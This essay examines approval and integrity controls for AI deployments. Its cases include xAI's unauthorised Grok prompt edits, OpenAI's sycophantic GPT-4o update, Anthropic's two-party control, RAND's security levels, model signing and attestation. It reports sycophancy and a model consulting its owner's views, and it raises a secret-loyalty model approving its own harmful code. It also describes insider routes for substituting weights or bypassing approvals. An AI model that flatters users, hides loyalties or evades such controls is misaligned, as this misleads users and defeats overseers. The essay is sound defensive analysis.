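xAI did publish prompts. The Decoder (2025) reported soon afterwards that they were on GitHub. The other two promises concern internal procedures, and there is no comparable outside confirmation that xAI carried them out. Nor is it clear that xAI has published every later change.

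Publishing the prompt is a limited control. Users could already read the prompt in February, which is how they caught the offending line, but only after it had taken effect. The copy on GitHub may also differ from the prompt the servers are using, because an employee can change the live prompt without updating the public copy. xAI could have its servers report a hash of the prompt they have loaded, which an outsider could compare with the hash of the published text. The outsider would then have to trust the servers' report, which is the problem that remote attestation is meant to solve.

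In July 2025 users objected to another edit to Grok's system prompt. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2025), in *Users accuse Elon Musk's Grok of a rightward tilt*, reported that xAI had told Grok to assume that viewpoints from the media were biased. He presented the edit as the company's and did not suggest that a rogue employee had made it. If xAI's reviewers approved it, the process worked and the critics disagree with the reviewers' judgement. Adding approvers would help in such a case only if one of them was likely to object.

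### The model that consulted Musk's views

The same month, Grok 4 was found to consult Musk's views on some political questions. *AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat* appears to mention this case, though its summary doesn't name the model, and describes the behaviour as systematic. After two unauthorised edits in five months, it would be natural to suspect that a third caused this behaviour.

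The model's habit of following Musk's opinions doesn't by itself show that anyone bypassed an approval, because several causes could produce the same answers. An employee could have added an instruction to follow Musk without approval, xAI could have approved such an instruction, or training could have produced the habit unintentionally. xAI's explanation is that a model that knows Musk owns the company that built it might infer that his opinions are relevant. In that case, nobody would have had to edit anything.

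To find out whether the model's behaviour came from an unauthorised change, an investigator would first compare the approved prompt and weights with those running on the servers. A mismatch would point to such a change. If they matched, the behaviour was already there when xAI approved the model, and the investigator would next ask whether the approvers knew about it. An instruction in the approved prompt or the training data would suggest that they did, or should have. A secret loyalty planted before approval could reach deployment without anyone bypassing the approval process.

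Even xAI's critics had trouble telling which edits led to which answers. In May, Grok also questioned the historical consensus on how many people were killed in the Holocaust, and The Decoder noted that xAI had not said whether the unauthorised prompt change caused this.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI's best-documented failure happened without anyone bypassing an approval. In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT, and the new version turned out to be sycophantic. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. According to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, 500 million people used ChatGPT each week.

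OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how the update got through. Before a release, the company ran automated tests of capability and behaviour, and safety evaluations that could block a launch. Experienced staff also talked to the model in what they called "vibe checks". Finally, a small share of users tried the new version in an A/B test, which compares people's responses to two versions of a product.

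The automated tests generally looked good, and users in the A/B test seemed to like the update. Some expert testers said the model "felt" slightly off, but they didn't name sycophancy as the problem, and several were more concerned about its tone and style. OpenAI launched the update despite these concerns and later called this "the wrong call". It did not disclose who made the decision or how many people had to agree.

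Willison (2025), a software developer who writes about AI, thought the biggest mistake was letting the automated tests and A/B results overrule the testers. That is largely fair, but it understates how hard the decision was at the time. Suppose one update in ten is bad, and testers sense something wrong with 60% of bad updates and 20% of good ones. Out of 100 updates, they would flag 6 of the 10 bad ones and 18 of the 90 good ones, so a company that always obeyed its testers would hold back three good updates for every bad one. These numbers are invented, but they show why a vague doubt is a good reason to test for longer and a weaker reason to cancel a release.

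The A/B results should have provided little reassurance, because the test relied partly on the same kind of thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings that OpenAI had added as a training signal. OpenAI believes the new signal helped weaken the main one that had kept sycophancy in check. People tend to like flattery, so a sycophantic update could score well in both training and the test. If users are as likely to approve of a bad update as a good one, their approval doesn't change the 25% probability.

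A second signature would probably not have prevented the launch, because another executive would have seen the same favourable numbers and the same vague doubts. A hash check would not have helped either, because the servers ran the model that OpenAI had approved. Better evidence might have prevented it. OpenAI was researching related problems, such as emotional reliance, but its release process had no test for sycophancy. It said it would add one.

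OpenAI also promised to treat behavioural problems, such as deception and unreliability, as grounds to block a launch, even when the evidence was a matter of judgement and the A/B test results looked good. In some cases, it planned an extra trial with users who volunteer to give feedback. The first promise could make a difference because it gives testers' doubts a formal place in the decision. It would be stronger if OpenAI had specified who can block a launch on these grounds and who can overrule that decision.

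The update also shows how much a company can change a model without changing its name. OpenAI had already released five major updates to GPT-4o's personality and helpfulness since May 2024. It expected this one to be subtle, so it didn't announce it in advance, and it gave little detail about the changes in its release notes. OpenAI later concluded that there is "no such thing as a 'small' launch". Each of these updates came from new training and had different weights, so approval of "GPT-4o" in 2024 couldn't sensibly cover them. A lab that applies its strictest review only to big launches may release a model to hundreds of millions of people after a lighter review.

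OpenAI corrected the mistake quickly. It finished the rollout on Friday 25 April and by Sunday saw that something was wrong. Late that night it edited the system prompt to reduce the harm, and on Monday it began restoring the earlier version, which took about a day. Mikhail Parakhin, a former Microsoft executive, suggested that a prompt alone could not fix the problem because fine-tuning had built the sycophancy into the weights (The Decoder, 2025). OpenAI needed to restore the old weights, which it had kept.

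Like xAI's May incident, OpenAI's Sunday edit changed a live system prompt late at night and in a hurry, but OpenAI says it made the edit as a company decision to limit a known harm. A rule requiring a full set of evaluations before any prompt change would have delayed the repair. A lab could instead let two people on call jointly approve an emergency edit that expires after a few days unless it passes the full review.

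## Two-party control at Anthropic and RAND's Security Level 3

In July 2023, Anthropic's *Frontier Model Security* recommended two-party control for every system that companies use to develop, train, host or deploy frontier models. The recommendation therefore covers deploying a model as well as protecting its weights. Anthropic said it was still introducing the control in its own systems.

The design has four steps:

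1. Nobody has standing access to the systems that are critical to production.
2. An engineer who needs to get in asks a coworker and gives a business reason.
3. If the coworker agrees, the engineer gets access for a limited time.
4. The access expires, and the engineer has to ask again.

Suppose an engineer at Tern's lab wants to find out why the model loads slowly on one type of chip. She asks for four hours of access to the weights, and a colleague approves. If a thief steals her password that night, after her access has expired, the thief would have to persuade a colleague to approve a new request in her name.

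Much of the protection comes from access expiring, even if the colleague approves every request. If 50 engineers have standing access, a thief can reach the weights through any of 50 accounts at any hour. If each engineer instead opens access for four hours a month, the weights are reachable for at most 200 of the month's roughly 730 hours.

The colleague's judgement matters more if the engineer herself is dishonest, but he has little information beyond who she is and the reason she gives for needing access. Once she has access, she could replace checkpoint 412 with checkpoint 395, and he would find out only if he watched her session or somebody checked the file afterwards.

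Anthropic also recommended two existing standards for secure software development. It said that together they would give every deployed model a chain of custody, meaning that someone could trace the model back to the company that developed it. Joint approval needs a stronger link, because a version of Tern that the directors had rejected would also trace back to Tern's lab. Anthropic suggested that governments could write these practices into their contracts with AI companies and cloud providers.

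### Anthropic's controls in May 2025

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy ties the company's safeguards to how dangerous a model could be. AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3) is a set of safeguards for models that could significantly help people with basic scientific training make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Anthropic activated these safeguards as a precaution when it launched Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, because it had not yet determined whether the model needed them. It said it might remove them if the model turned out to be less dangerous.

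Anthropic says the security half of ASL-3 involved more than 100 controls. It described the main ones in *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025).

An automated system now supports two-party control. Any employee who needs access to model weights must authenticate with a physical security key, give a justification and get a second person's authorisation at the time of the request. The permission expires automatically.

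Anthropic applied change management to code repositories that contain model weights and security infrastructure. It required additional reviews for some changes, named teams to own the most critical parts of the code, and made engineers sign each change cryptographically.

**Lists of permitted software** stop company devices from running any other programs. Anthropic expected this to block less sophisticated malware.

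**Limits on outgoing data** slow down anyone who tries to copy the weights out of the secure environment. If Tern's lab capped outgoing traffic at one megabyte per second, copying the one-terabyte file would take more than eleven days, which would give the security team time to notice. Anthropic called its own limits preliminary.

Anthropic's 2025 description of two-party control is more specific than its 2023 recommendation, but narrower. In 2023 Anthropic recommended the control for all systems used in development, training, hosting and deployment, whereas the 2025 description covers access to weights. Anthropic may well use two-party control elsewhere, but that description doesn't establish that it does.

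Anthropic could have replaced two-party control with another measure without amending its policy. An earlier version of the policy stated that insider threat programmes should require multi-party controls, but the version in force in May 2025 set broad criteria, such as "access management", and left the company to decide how to meet them.

Anthropic also acknowledged gaps in the controls and listed "resolving and reducing exceptions and bypasses to our controls" among its next steps. Every large company has such exceptions, often for good reasons, but requiring a second approval gives no protection where staff can bypass the requirement. Anthropic said outside auditors had reviewed the initial design and suggested important improvements, but a design audit can't show how often staff bypass the controls.

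### Theft and substitution

Anthropic wrote the ASL-3 security standard to prevent theft. To meet it, Anthropic must be "highly protected against most attackers' attempts at stealing model weights". Some controls that make the weights hard to steal may also make them hard to replace.

| Control | Effect on theft of weights | Effect on substitution or tampering |
|---|---|---|
| Two-party control | Strong against a stolen account, weaker against a dishonest employee with a plausible reason | Similar, if the same permission is needed to write to the weights as to read them |
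| Change management | Indirect, by protecting the code that guards the weights | Useful against changes to the code that loads the weights |
| Permitted software | Keeps some malware off staff devices | Little, since a swapped weights file is data and not a program |
| Limits on outgoing data | Strong, once the limits are low enough | None, since the attacker brings a file in or edits one in place |

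Change management probably does more than two-party control to prevent substitution. Anthropic's 2023 design allowed no person persistent access to the weights, but serving software needs it because it reads the weights whenever it starts, without an employee making a request each time. An attacker who can't get permission to touch Tern's weights might therefore alter the program that loads them so that it fetches checkpoint 395. A second reviewer of that program might catch the change.

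Anthropic also reported a build pipeline that verifies signatures, which should help confirm that software came from the expected source. Whether the same method can cover model weights depends on hardware and signing, and signing only the program that loads the weights would not settle the question.

None of the four controls is a release approval. The person who approves an engineer's access to Tern's weights decides whether she has a good reason for it, and has no say in whether Tern is safe enough to use. The controls don't govern internal deployment either. Tern's researchers could use checkpoint 380 all day through an internal chat window without asking permission, because they wouldn't need access to the file. Somebody had to load checkpoint 380 onto a server first, and a colleague may have approved that. But the approval would have covered four hours of access for a named engineer,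 and the researchers might then use the model for a month.

Anthropic came closest to addressing deployment when it required the partners that host its models to have equivalent security, including code review by several people, integrity verification, audit logs and "access approval controls for model deployments". The last phrase could mean that someone must approve each deployment, but "access" suggests it more likely means approving who can reach a deployed model.

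Published accounts from different companies are hard to compare because they describe controls on different decisions. Anthropic's second approval covered access to weights, xAI's code review covered changes to Grok's prompt, and the safety board OpenAI shared with Microsoft covered public releases. None of these accounts shows that a company applied its rule to all three decisions.

### The dispute over insiders

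Anthropic's ASL-3 standard covers "basic insider risk," which Anthropic defined as risk from insiders who have neither persistent nor time-limited access to systems that process model weights. Anthropic said it would implement robust controls against these insiders. The standard excludes "sophisticated insider risk," which comes from insiders who have persistent access to those systems or can request time-limited access. It also excludes insiders whom a state has compromised.

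Under this definition, an ordinary engineer who can request access counts as a "sophisticated" insider. Such engineers are the people who use two-party control, so Anthropic applied the control to them without claiming that its defences as a whole would stop them. It said only that the control made it less likely that the compromise of one account would expose the weights. Senior executives who can request access would also fall outside the standard, as would most of the staff who worry Banerjee and Aarne. Anthropic said it would keep improving its defences against more sophisticated insiders.

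The definition led to an argument online about whether cloud companies' staff count as insiders, a question that a critic of the policy asked. Amazon, Google and Microsoft run data centres that hold Anthropic's models, and their employees can physically reach the machines.

The critic argued that Anthropic has a problem whether or not data-centre staff and executives count as sophisticated insiders. If they do, the standard excludes perhaps 2,000 to 3,000 people, when most readers would expect 50 to 100. If they don't, the standard covers them as outside attackers, and Anthropic must be highly protected against them. The critic doubted that it was, because they thought a moderately skilled team with unlimited access to a typical rack of servers could extract the weights. They concluded that Anthropic was probably breaking its own policy.

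An Anthropic employee replied that they had understood "sophisticated insiders" to mean people with authorised access to the weights, and that few people at partner companies have such access. The employee had asked around and still wasn't sure why the policy used the wider wording. On this reading, the standard covers a data-centre worker who has physical access to the machines but no authorised access to the weights. The employee's impression was that Anthropic was highly protected against such people, but they said the judgement wasn't theirs to make and that they didn't know every detail of how the company had vetted its partners.

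Another participant defended the cloud companies, citing Amazon's Nitro system, the hardware and software beneath its cloud servers. Amazon designed Nitro to give its employees no way to reach customers' data, and the security firm NCC Group reviewed the design and found no gaps. The critic answered that attackers with physical access to the hardware have a long record of defeating such protections.

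The critic seems right about the wording. Somebody who can log in to a machine has access to it in the ordinary sense, and an employee who had asked colleagues couldn't explain why the policy was written that way. It is harder to tell whether Anthropic was actually exposed. The Nitro design is good evidence that an administrator couldn't log in, but weaker evidence that somebody with tools and a few undisturbed hours at the rack couldn't get in. Neither side had results from an attack on these machines.

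The whole exchange was about theft. A hosting company's employee who wanted to change how Claude behaves would instead have to alter the model or its settings while keeping the service running normally. Anthropic's demand that partners verify integrity is relevant to this risk, but it would be more reassuring if the company had explained who performs the verification, because a partner that checks its own servers is relying on the same people who might have tampered with them.

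### RAND's five levels and Security Level 3

Anthropic's ASL-3 is easy to confuse with RAND's Security Level 3 (SL3). RAND (2024) set out five security levels for protecting model weights, each designed to stop a stronger class of attacker, from amateurs to the most capable states. It identified 38 ways to attack, in nine categories, and estimated how likely each class of attacker was to succeed. For example, an amateur might have less than a 20% chance of finding and exploiting an existing flaw in the software that runs a model, while the most capable state would have more than an 80% chance.

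The 2024 study focused on theft and misuse. RAND recommended that labs keep all copies of the weights on a few monitored systems, reduce the number of people with access, and run insider threat programmes. It considered these and its other priority measures feasible within a year, and said none was widely used. It offered the security levels as guidelines, not a compliance regime.

In August 2026, RAND's *Achieving AI Model Weight Security Level 3 (SL3)* turned the third level into a detailed framework of 262 controls against organised cybercrime and insider threats. The controls address 31 methods of attack that RAND considers highly feasible, and RAND designed them for a company to introduce in stages over six to 12 months. A lab starting from nothing would have to add between five and ten controls a week. Most frontier labs presumably have many of them already, so their pace would be slower.

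RAND adapted the controls from Special Publication 800-53, a catalogue of security controls from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). Three entries in that catalogue resemble the proposal for joint approval and weight checks.

NIST's dual authorisation control, AC-3(2), requires two authorised people to approve certain commands or actions, chosen by the organisation, before a system carries them out. NIST suggests rotating the people involved to make collusion harder, and considering whether the delay would be dangerous in an emergency. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) quotes this control and adds guidance for Security Level 5, the highest level.

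CM-3, the entry on change control, requires the organisation to decide which types of change it will control, review each proposed change for its effect on security, approve or reject it, and keep a record. The basic control doesn't specify how many people must approve a change. A separate entry, CM-5(4), adds dual authorisation for changes to components the organisation names.

**Integrity checking.** SI-7 requires tools that detect unauthorised changes to chosen software, firmware and information, together with a planned response when they find one.

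All of these controls contain blanks for the lab to fill in, and its protection depends on what it writes there. If Tern's lab writes "reading the weights" into the dual authorisation control, it gets roughly what Anthropic described. If it writes "loading a new checkpoint onto a production server", it gets close to Banerjee and Aarne's proposal, and the second person approves a specific act rather than four hours of unspecified work. It could add "editing the system prompt" to close the gap that xAI's employees found. A lab could also fill in only a minor administrative command and still truthfully report that it enforces dual authorisation.

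The catalogue has more than a thousand entries, including the optional additions, so not all of them belong to SL3. Readers could learn about joint approval from a company's claim to have reached SL3 only if they knew which of these controls the claim covered and which actions the company had listed.

Integrity checks also need a reference to compare the weights against. In a separate list of controls for deployed models, RAND recommends regularly verifying weights with hashes, checksums and digital signatures, and keeping a central inventory of the models in production. The inventory would be the natural place to store the hash of each approved checkpoint. Requiring two people to approve changes to the inventory would stop a single administrator from adding a bad checkpoint. This would add little work, because a lab adds production models far less often than it changes code.

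### Protection at the highest level

SL3 is meant to stop criminals and insiders. Thiergart and colleagues describe SL5 as security that could plausibly stop the most cyber-capable institutions in the world, even when attacking the lab is among their top priorities. RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026) sets out a design for a data centre that would reach this level and protect the weights from tampering as well as theft. The data centre would split its systems into strictly separate parts and use data diodes, which let information travel in only one direction. Its designers would prove mathematically that certain components behave as specified.

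RAND says that operators could build these facilities today with proven technology, but that limited connectivity, fixed software and restricted physical access make them unsuitable for general use. It recommends them for national security, emergency response and trial projects.

Fixed software would remove much of the approval problem, because few changes would need approval. It would also prevent quick repairs such as OpenAI's emergency edit to GPT-4o's system prompt, and a company with hundreds of millions of users will want to be able to make them. For an ordinary commercial service, a lab would do better to allow changes and require two people to approve each one.

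Frontier labs seem to be some way from this level. Gupta, in *OpenAI and Anthropic systems vulnerable to Chinese and other government hackers*, summarises a Financial Times report that security reviews put OpenAI and Anthropic at or below Level 3. Brianna Rosen, who once worked on the National Security Council and has researched how the two companies protect their systems, told the newspaper that they were "not even fully at Rand SL-3". She said stronger protection would require isolating systems from outside networks, controlling supply chains more tightly and limiting employees' access, which could slow development of new models.

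The evidence for this serious claim is thin. Daily Sabah's *OpenAI, Anthropic models vulnerable to state-backed hackers* attributes the assessment to two people familiar with the matter and says Reuters could not verify it. The coverage mostly concerned Chinese hackers, whom Level 3 was not meant to stop. But if Rosen is right, the companies also fall short against some of the criminals and insiders whom Level 3 does address. Level 3 has 262 controls, so a company can miss it for many reasons, and we can't tell from the assessment whether joint approval is one of the weak points.

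Anne Neuberger, a former deputy national security adviser, thought that the labs "could do a lot more" and that the government should require it. Rosen argued that the labs would also need government help, such as classified assessments of the threats they face.

### Reviewing code that models write

Code review is the most common form of second approval at a software company, and AI is changing what it accomplishes. Anthropic reported in May 2025 that it was using Claude to help review routine code changes, especially in less sensitive files, so that the extra reviews under ASL-3 would not slow its engineers.

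One of Claude's jobs was to help re-review small updates to already approved changes. This is a much smaller version of the swapped checkpoint problem. Suppose an engineer proposes a change, a colleague approves it, and the engineer then fixes a typing error before adding it to the main code. If the approval still stands, she could alter anything else at the same time, but if it lapses, the colleague has to review the change again an hour later and will probably skim it. A model that compares the two versions and lists every difference would be useful, because the task is narrow and the colleague can easily confirm the result.

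Judging a whole change is harder, and reviewers will have more changes to judge. Suppose Tern's engineers can spare 100 hours a day for review and produce 200 changes a day. Each change gets 30 minutes. If AI tools raise the number to 1,000 and review time stays the same, each gets six minutes. That is not long enough to understand an unfamiliar change to the program that loads the weights, and Pistillo and colleagues expected this kind of pressure to lead to rubber-stamping.

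The lab could let a model handle the 800 most routine changes, which would again give people 30 minutes for each of the other 200. Security would then depend heavily on how the lab sorts the changes. If a model decides which ones look routine, an attacker will write a harmful change that looks routine. The author has less room to manipulate the sorting if the lab sorts by location, so that any change to the loading program goes to a person on the team that owns it. Anthropic's practice of naming teams to own critical parts of the code fits this approach. Sorting by location can still miss harmful changes, because critical programs often rely on ordinary ones that nobody thought to protect.

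Regardless of workload, AI also weakens the two-person rule because fewer people may read the code. When an engineer wrote her own code and a colleague reviewed it, two people had normally read it. If she submits a model's code without reading it closely, her colleague may be the only person who has. If he relies on a model's review, perhaps nobody has read it, although the records still show an author and an approver. Signatures don't reveal this, because they show that the code was signed with her key but not how long she spent on it.

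If the same model writes the code and reviews it, it is likely to have the same blind spots in both roles, so c in the earlier formula is high for those mistakes. A model with a secret loyalty would be worse, since it could write a harmful change and then approve it. Using another company's model for the review would make shared blind spots less likely. For changes to the small amount of code that loads weights, checks hashes or enforces approvals, a lab could also require two people other than the requester to read the change and confirm that they have. Doing this for all code would take a lot of staff time, but this code should change rarely.

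Requests for access to weights are easier for human approvers to handle. If 50 engineers each ask once a month, the lab gets fewer than two requests a day, and a colleague has time to ask questions about each. He should ask whether an AI agent will be doing the work. Anthropic's rule requires an employee with a physical key, which an agent doesn't have, but an agent working in the engineer's session could use the access she has obtained. It might run thousands of commands in four hours, and her colleague would have approved all of them based on one sentence about slow loading.

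## Signed weights and hardware that reports what it has loaded

After an engineer has had access to the weights, somebody has to compare the file on the server with the approved one. Most of the tools for this already exist, because engineers built them to protect ordinary software. For Tern, the full chain would run as follows:

1. The lab computes a hash of checkpoint 412.
2. The approvers sign the hash.
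3. The launch system refuses to start a server with anything unsigned.
4. The server checks the weights as it reads them from disk.
5. The hardware issues a signed report of what the server has loaded.

At each step the lab has to trust somebody different.

### Hashing and signing a checkpoint

A checkpoint is usually a folder that holds the model's weights, split over many files, along with settings and a tokenizer, which cuts text into the pieces the model reads. The Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), an industry group, published a standard way to sign such a folder in June 2025. *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification* (Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues, 2025) explains that the signing program hashes every file, lists the hashes and signs the list. If someone alters a file, its hash no longer matches the list, and if they alter the list, the signature check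 fails. The signature sits in a separate file, so nobody has to repackage the model.

The lab signs a file with a private key, and others check the signature with the matching public key. Anyone who holds the private key can make a bad file look approved, so it matters where the lab keeps it. The specification leaves that choice open. A company can use its own certificate system, a bare key, or Sigstore, a set of tools that ties each signature to the signer's login. Google recommends Sigstore by default, because developers then have no long-lived key to guard and anyone can audit the signatures in a public log. A frontier lab may not want a public log to show that it has just signed an unannounced model. It could run a private copy of Sigstore, but then it would control the log, and outsiders would gain little from it.

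In April 2025 Google released the first stable version of a model signing library with the chipmaker NVIDIA and the security company HiddenLayer. It advised developers to sign a model during training and to verify the signature before every use, including when another training run starts from that model. Google said its main assumption was that the training infrastructure is trustworthy. An attacker who controls the training machines will get a valid signature on a bad model.

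NVIDIA has used the OpenSSF format since March 2025 to sign all the models it publishes in NGC, its download catalogue. According to NVIDIA's *Bringing Verifiable Trust to AI Models*, the company signs each model just before publication, and customers check the signature with NVIDIA's public certificate and an open-source tool. NVIDIA holds the private key, so the signature shows only that a file is the one NVIDIA published. The catalogue's copy of Llama 3.1, a model made by Meta, carries the "signed" badge, but that signature presumably covers NVIDIA's copy and not Meta's original. Customers also download the certificate from NVIDIA, so they have to trust that nobody has taken over the site that supplies it.

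A signature check is useful only after the checker has decided whose signatures to accept. *Signing ML Artifacts* (Coalition for Secure AI, 2026) makes this point about signed claims in general. If Tern's training system automatically signs every checkpoint it saves, the servers also need to check for the directors' signatures.

### A signature that needs several people

Each director keeps a private key on a physical device, and the servers refuse any model that lacks both signatures. If the evaluators put the hash of the checkpoint they tested in their report, a simple program can detect a mismatch before anyone signs.

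Some of the signers can be machines. In an example from Google Cloud, a launch policy requires a central build system, a vulnerability scanner and a team of quality engineers to each sign a program. An attacker who takes over the scanner still needs the other two signatures. Tern's lab could likewise require signatures from both the directors and the system that runs its safety tests.

Requiring both of two directors means that either one can hold up a launch by going on holiday. The lab could instead name five key holders and accept any two. Suppose an attacker has a 1% chance of stealing any given key, and each key holder is out of reach 10% of the time. If these events are independent, the rules compare like this:

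| Rule | Chance that an attacker steals enough keys | Chance that too few key holders are available |
|---|---|---|
| One key holder | 1 in 100 | 10% |
| Both of two | 1 in 10,000 | 19% |
| Any two of five | About 1 in 1,000 | 0.05% |

Requiring any two of five signatures looks like a good compromise on these invented numbers, but the table leaves out a drawback. An executive who wants Tern released can ask each key holder in turn, and if three refuse, the other two can still approve it. Requiring one signature from the launch team and one from a separate safety team would prevent this, and each team could still have several key holders.

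Two keys also provide less protection if one administrator controls both. *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025), by Anthropic and the security company Pattern Labs, describes an attacker who takes over a cloud administrator's account, edits the policy on an encryption key and decrypts the weights. A similar edit to the policy on a signing key could let one person sign for both directors. Physical devices avoid that problem, but whoever maintains the list of public keys that the servers accept could still add a key of their own. Changes to the list should therefore require the same two signatures as a release.

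A signature also stays valid after the signers change their minds. If the directors signed checkpoint 380 for a trial in March and discovered a serious fault in April, the servers would still accept it in May. Pattern Labs and Anthropic warn about a similar attack, in which someone brings back a retired program that has a known flaw but can still decrypt the weights because nobody removed its permission. The lab needs a way to withdraw approvals one at a time. Cancelling every old approval at each release would be simpler, but it would also block the last good version, which a lab may need to restore quickly, as OpenAI had to with an earlier GPT-4o.

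### Refusing to launch anything else

A signature offers protection only if a program checks it and refuses to continue when the check fails. Among companies that build frontier models, Google has the best-documented example of such a check, although it covers software in general. Google's Borg system starts more than four billion containers (packaged programs) a week on the company's machines, according to Google Cloud. Google's *Binary Authorization for Borg* describes the check these programs had to pass as of May 2024.

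An engineer's change to the code normally needs approval from at least one other engineer. An isolated build system then turns the code into a program and signs a certificate recording which source files went into it. When someone asks Borg to run the program, Borg checks it against the policy for that service, and only then issues the credentials the program needs to talk to other services. An employee who has permission to deploy still can't start a program that fails the check. The policy is code, so changes to it need review too. By default, settings supplied at launch also need review. If a company kept its chatbot's system prompt among those settings, an employee couldn't change it alone.

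This approach requires trusting the build system, the reviewers and the people who run the check. Google says it controls these enforcement systems tightly. It also rechecks running programs at least once a day and notifies the service's owners if a program no longer meets the policy, but this is less useful if an owner is the person who bypassed the policy.

In an emergency, an engineer can override the launch check by setting a flag and giving a reason. The system logs a snapshot of the code and notifies both the service's team and the central security team. Google doesn't mention requiring a second person's approval, so the override appears to let one engineer run unreviewed code. That is reasonable for restoring a broken service, but releasing a new model is rarely urgent, so a lab could omit the override for model releases.

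The system is meant to stop employees from accessing user data on their own. Google describes it as a check on code and configuration, and doesn't say that Borg compares model weights with an approved checkpoint. Services without access to sensitive data may have a looser policy or none, and Google uses alternative controls for the "iterative development of machine learning code", where review before every run would be impractical. Much internal use of an unreleased model could fall under one of these exceptions. For example, a researcher testing an unreleased checkpoint on a set of problems is doing development work that may not involve user data. The stricter policy would apply if Google counts unreleased weights as sensitive data, but that is unclear from its description.

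Every lab will need an exception like this, because researchers may load hundreds of experimental checkpoints a week and two directors can't sign them all. Google attaches its policies to the service rather than the program, so the same program can face different rules in different places. Tern's lab could do the same. A checkpoint would need only the automatic signature from training to run on isolated research machines, but it would need both directors' signatures to run in the assistant that all staff use or in any service that can write to the lab's code. The researchers could then have experimented freely with checkpoint 380, but they couldn't have given it write access for a month without anyone's approval.

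### Checking each block as it is read

Suppose a server hashes Tern's file at 9:00, finds it correct and starts loading it at 9:05. Anyone who controls the storage could swap the file in between. Tinfoil (2026), a company that serves AI models on hardware designed to prove what it is running, gives this as its reason for not relying on signatures alone. It uses a hash tree to check the data during loading.

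Tern's file is a little under one tebibyte (1 TiB), so we can round up to 2^40 bytes. The lab cuts it into 4 KiB (2^12-byte) blocks, which gives 2^40 / 2^12 = 2^28 blocks, and hashes each one. A hash takes up 32 bytes, so 128 of them fill another 4 KiB block. The lab then hashes those blocks of hashes, packs the results 128 to a block, and repeats this until a single block remains.

| Level | Number of 4 KiB blocks |
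|---|---|
| Weights | 2^28 = 268,435,456 |
| First level of hashes | 2^21 = 2,097,152 |
| Second level | 2^14 = 16,384 |
| Third level | 2^7 = 128 |
| Fourth level | 1 |

The hash of the last block is the root hash. It is only 32 bytes long but covers the whole terabyte, so the directors can sign this one number.

To check a block of weights, the server hashes it and compares the result with the entry in the first level. It then hashes that first-level block and compares the result with the entry in the second level, and so on up to the root. This requires computing five hashes and reading at most four extra blocks (16 KiB in total), so the server can run the check on every disk read. The four levels of hashes take up about 8 GiB, or 0.8% of the file. Tinfoil measured the same overhead on real models.

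Tinfoil does all this with dm-verity, a part of the Linux operating system that Android phones have long used to detect tampering with their system files. The software that runs the model needs no changes, and it gets an error instead of the data if a block fails the check.

The check mainly slows start-up. In Tinfoil's own tests, building the tree for a 554 GB model took about 13 minutes, but this has to happen only once per model. Loading from a fast disk took about 80% longer with the check, so if Tern normally loads in five minutes, it would take nine. Large clusters restart machines often, but even if each of 1,000 servers restarted once a day, the lab would lose only about 67 of its 24,000 daily server-hours, or less than 0.3%. The delay would matter more after an outage, when every server has to load the model at once and there will be pressure to turn the check off. A server that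 holds only part of Tern has to check only the blocks it reads, which is another advantage over hashing the whole file.

dm-verity leaves two gaps. It checks data as it is read from disk, so it won't detect changes someone makes to the weights later, in the memory of the chips that run the model. It also relies on the root hash the server is given. An administrator who can supply a different root hash can load a different model, and every block will still pass the check.

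### Having the hardware report what it loaded

Remote attestation lets someone other than the administrator see the root hash. As a suitable machine starts up, its hardware hashes the software and settings and signs the result with a key that traces back to the manufacturer. A verifier elsewhere checks the signature and compares the hashes with a list of expected values. The software usually runs in a trusted execution environment, a part of the machine that encrypts its memory so that even the system's administrators can't read or alter it.

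The hardware's report describes the machine at launch, before it has loaded any weights. Tinfoil therefore puts the root hash among the start-up settings, which the hardware includes in its report. The report then covers both the root hash and the program that enforces it, so the server can load only one set of weights. *Attestable Audit* (2026) instead describes an open-source server that hashes the weights after loading them and adds the hash to the signed evidence. The verifier can believe that hash because they have read the server's code and the hardware has confirmed that this code is running.

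Neither method requires the lab to show anyone its weights. An outside evaluator who had recorded the 32-byte hash of checkpoint 412 could use it to confirm that a server was running that checkpoint. Tern's customers would learn less, because they couldn't download the weights and compute the root hash themselves, as anyone can with a public model. They could only confirm that they were getting the same weights as yesterday, or the ones the lab had announced. That check would still reveal an unannounced update.

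The lab can also make the weights unusable on a server that hasn't passed attestation. It stores Tern encrypted and gives the decryption key to a keyserver, a separate machine that releases the key only after checking an attestation report. Pattern Labs and Anthropic describe the exchange in a paper on keeping weights and users' data confidential. The protected program sends the keyserver its report and a fresh public key. The keyserver checks the report and encrypts its reply with that public key, so only this program can read it. Encryption wouldn't stop someone from loading a different model, so a lab worried about substitution would need the hash check as well.

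Whoever runs the keyserver decides which machines may run the model. Anthropic's *Confidential Inference via Trusted Virtual Machines* (2025) says the company was exploring arrangements in which other parties check the trusted code and manage independent keyservers. The purpose was confidentiality, but the same arrangement could support joint approval. An outside body that holds the key can prevent an unapproved model from starting, while an auditor can only object after finding one. The outside body could also take down the service by mistake, which may make companies reluctant to hand over the key.

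### Who has to be trusted

*FlashProve-Next* (2026), which proposes a mathematical alternative to attestation, objects that attestation shifts trust to the vendor's keys and firmware and to the chip's resistance to leaks. The verifier has to trust the manufacturer's whole product instead of the lab's word. That is still an improvement if the worry is a dishonest lab employee, since the manufacturer has little reason to help one.

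The verifier must also know what the measured software does. A report that a server is running the program with a certain hash is no use to someone who has never seen the program. Pattern Labs and Anthropic recommend letting every party read the source code, then having each build the program separately and compare the results. If only one party builds the program, the others can't be sure that the build matches the source.

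Somebody also has to check the hardware's reports. Cohere, which develops language models, offers an encrypted service that uses Intel Trust Authority for this, according to Cohere's *Confidential Computing Primer*. On Intel processors, this means the same company makes the hardware and checks its reports. NVIDIA's *Trust & Threat Model* lists physical attacks and a compromised attestation or key-release administrator among the dangers that the company's design doesn't protect against.

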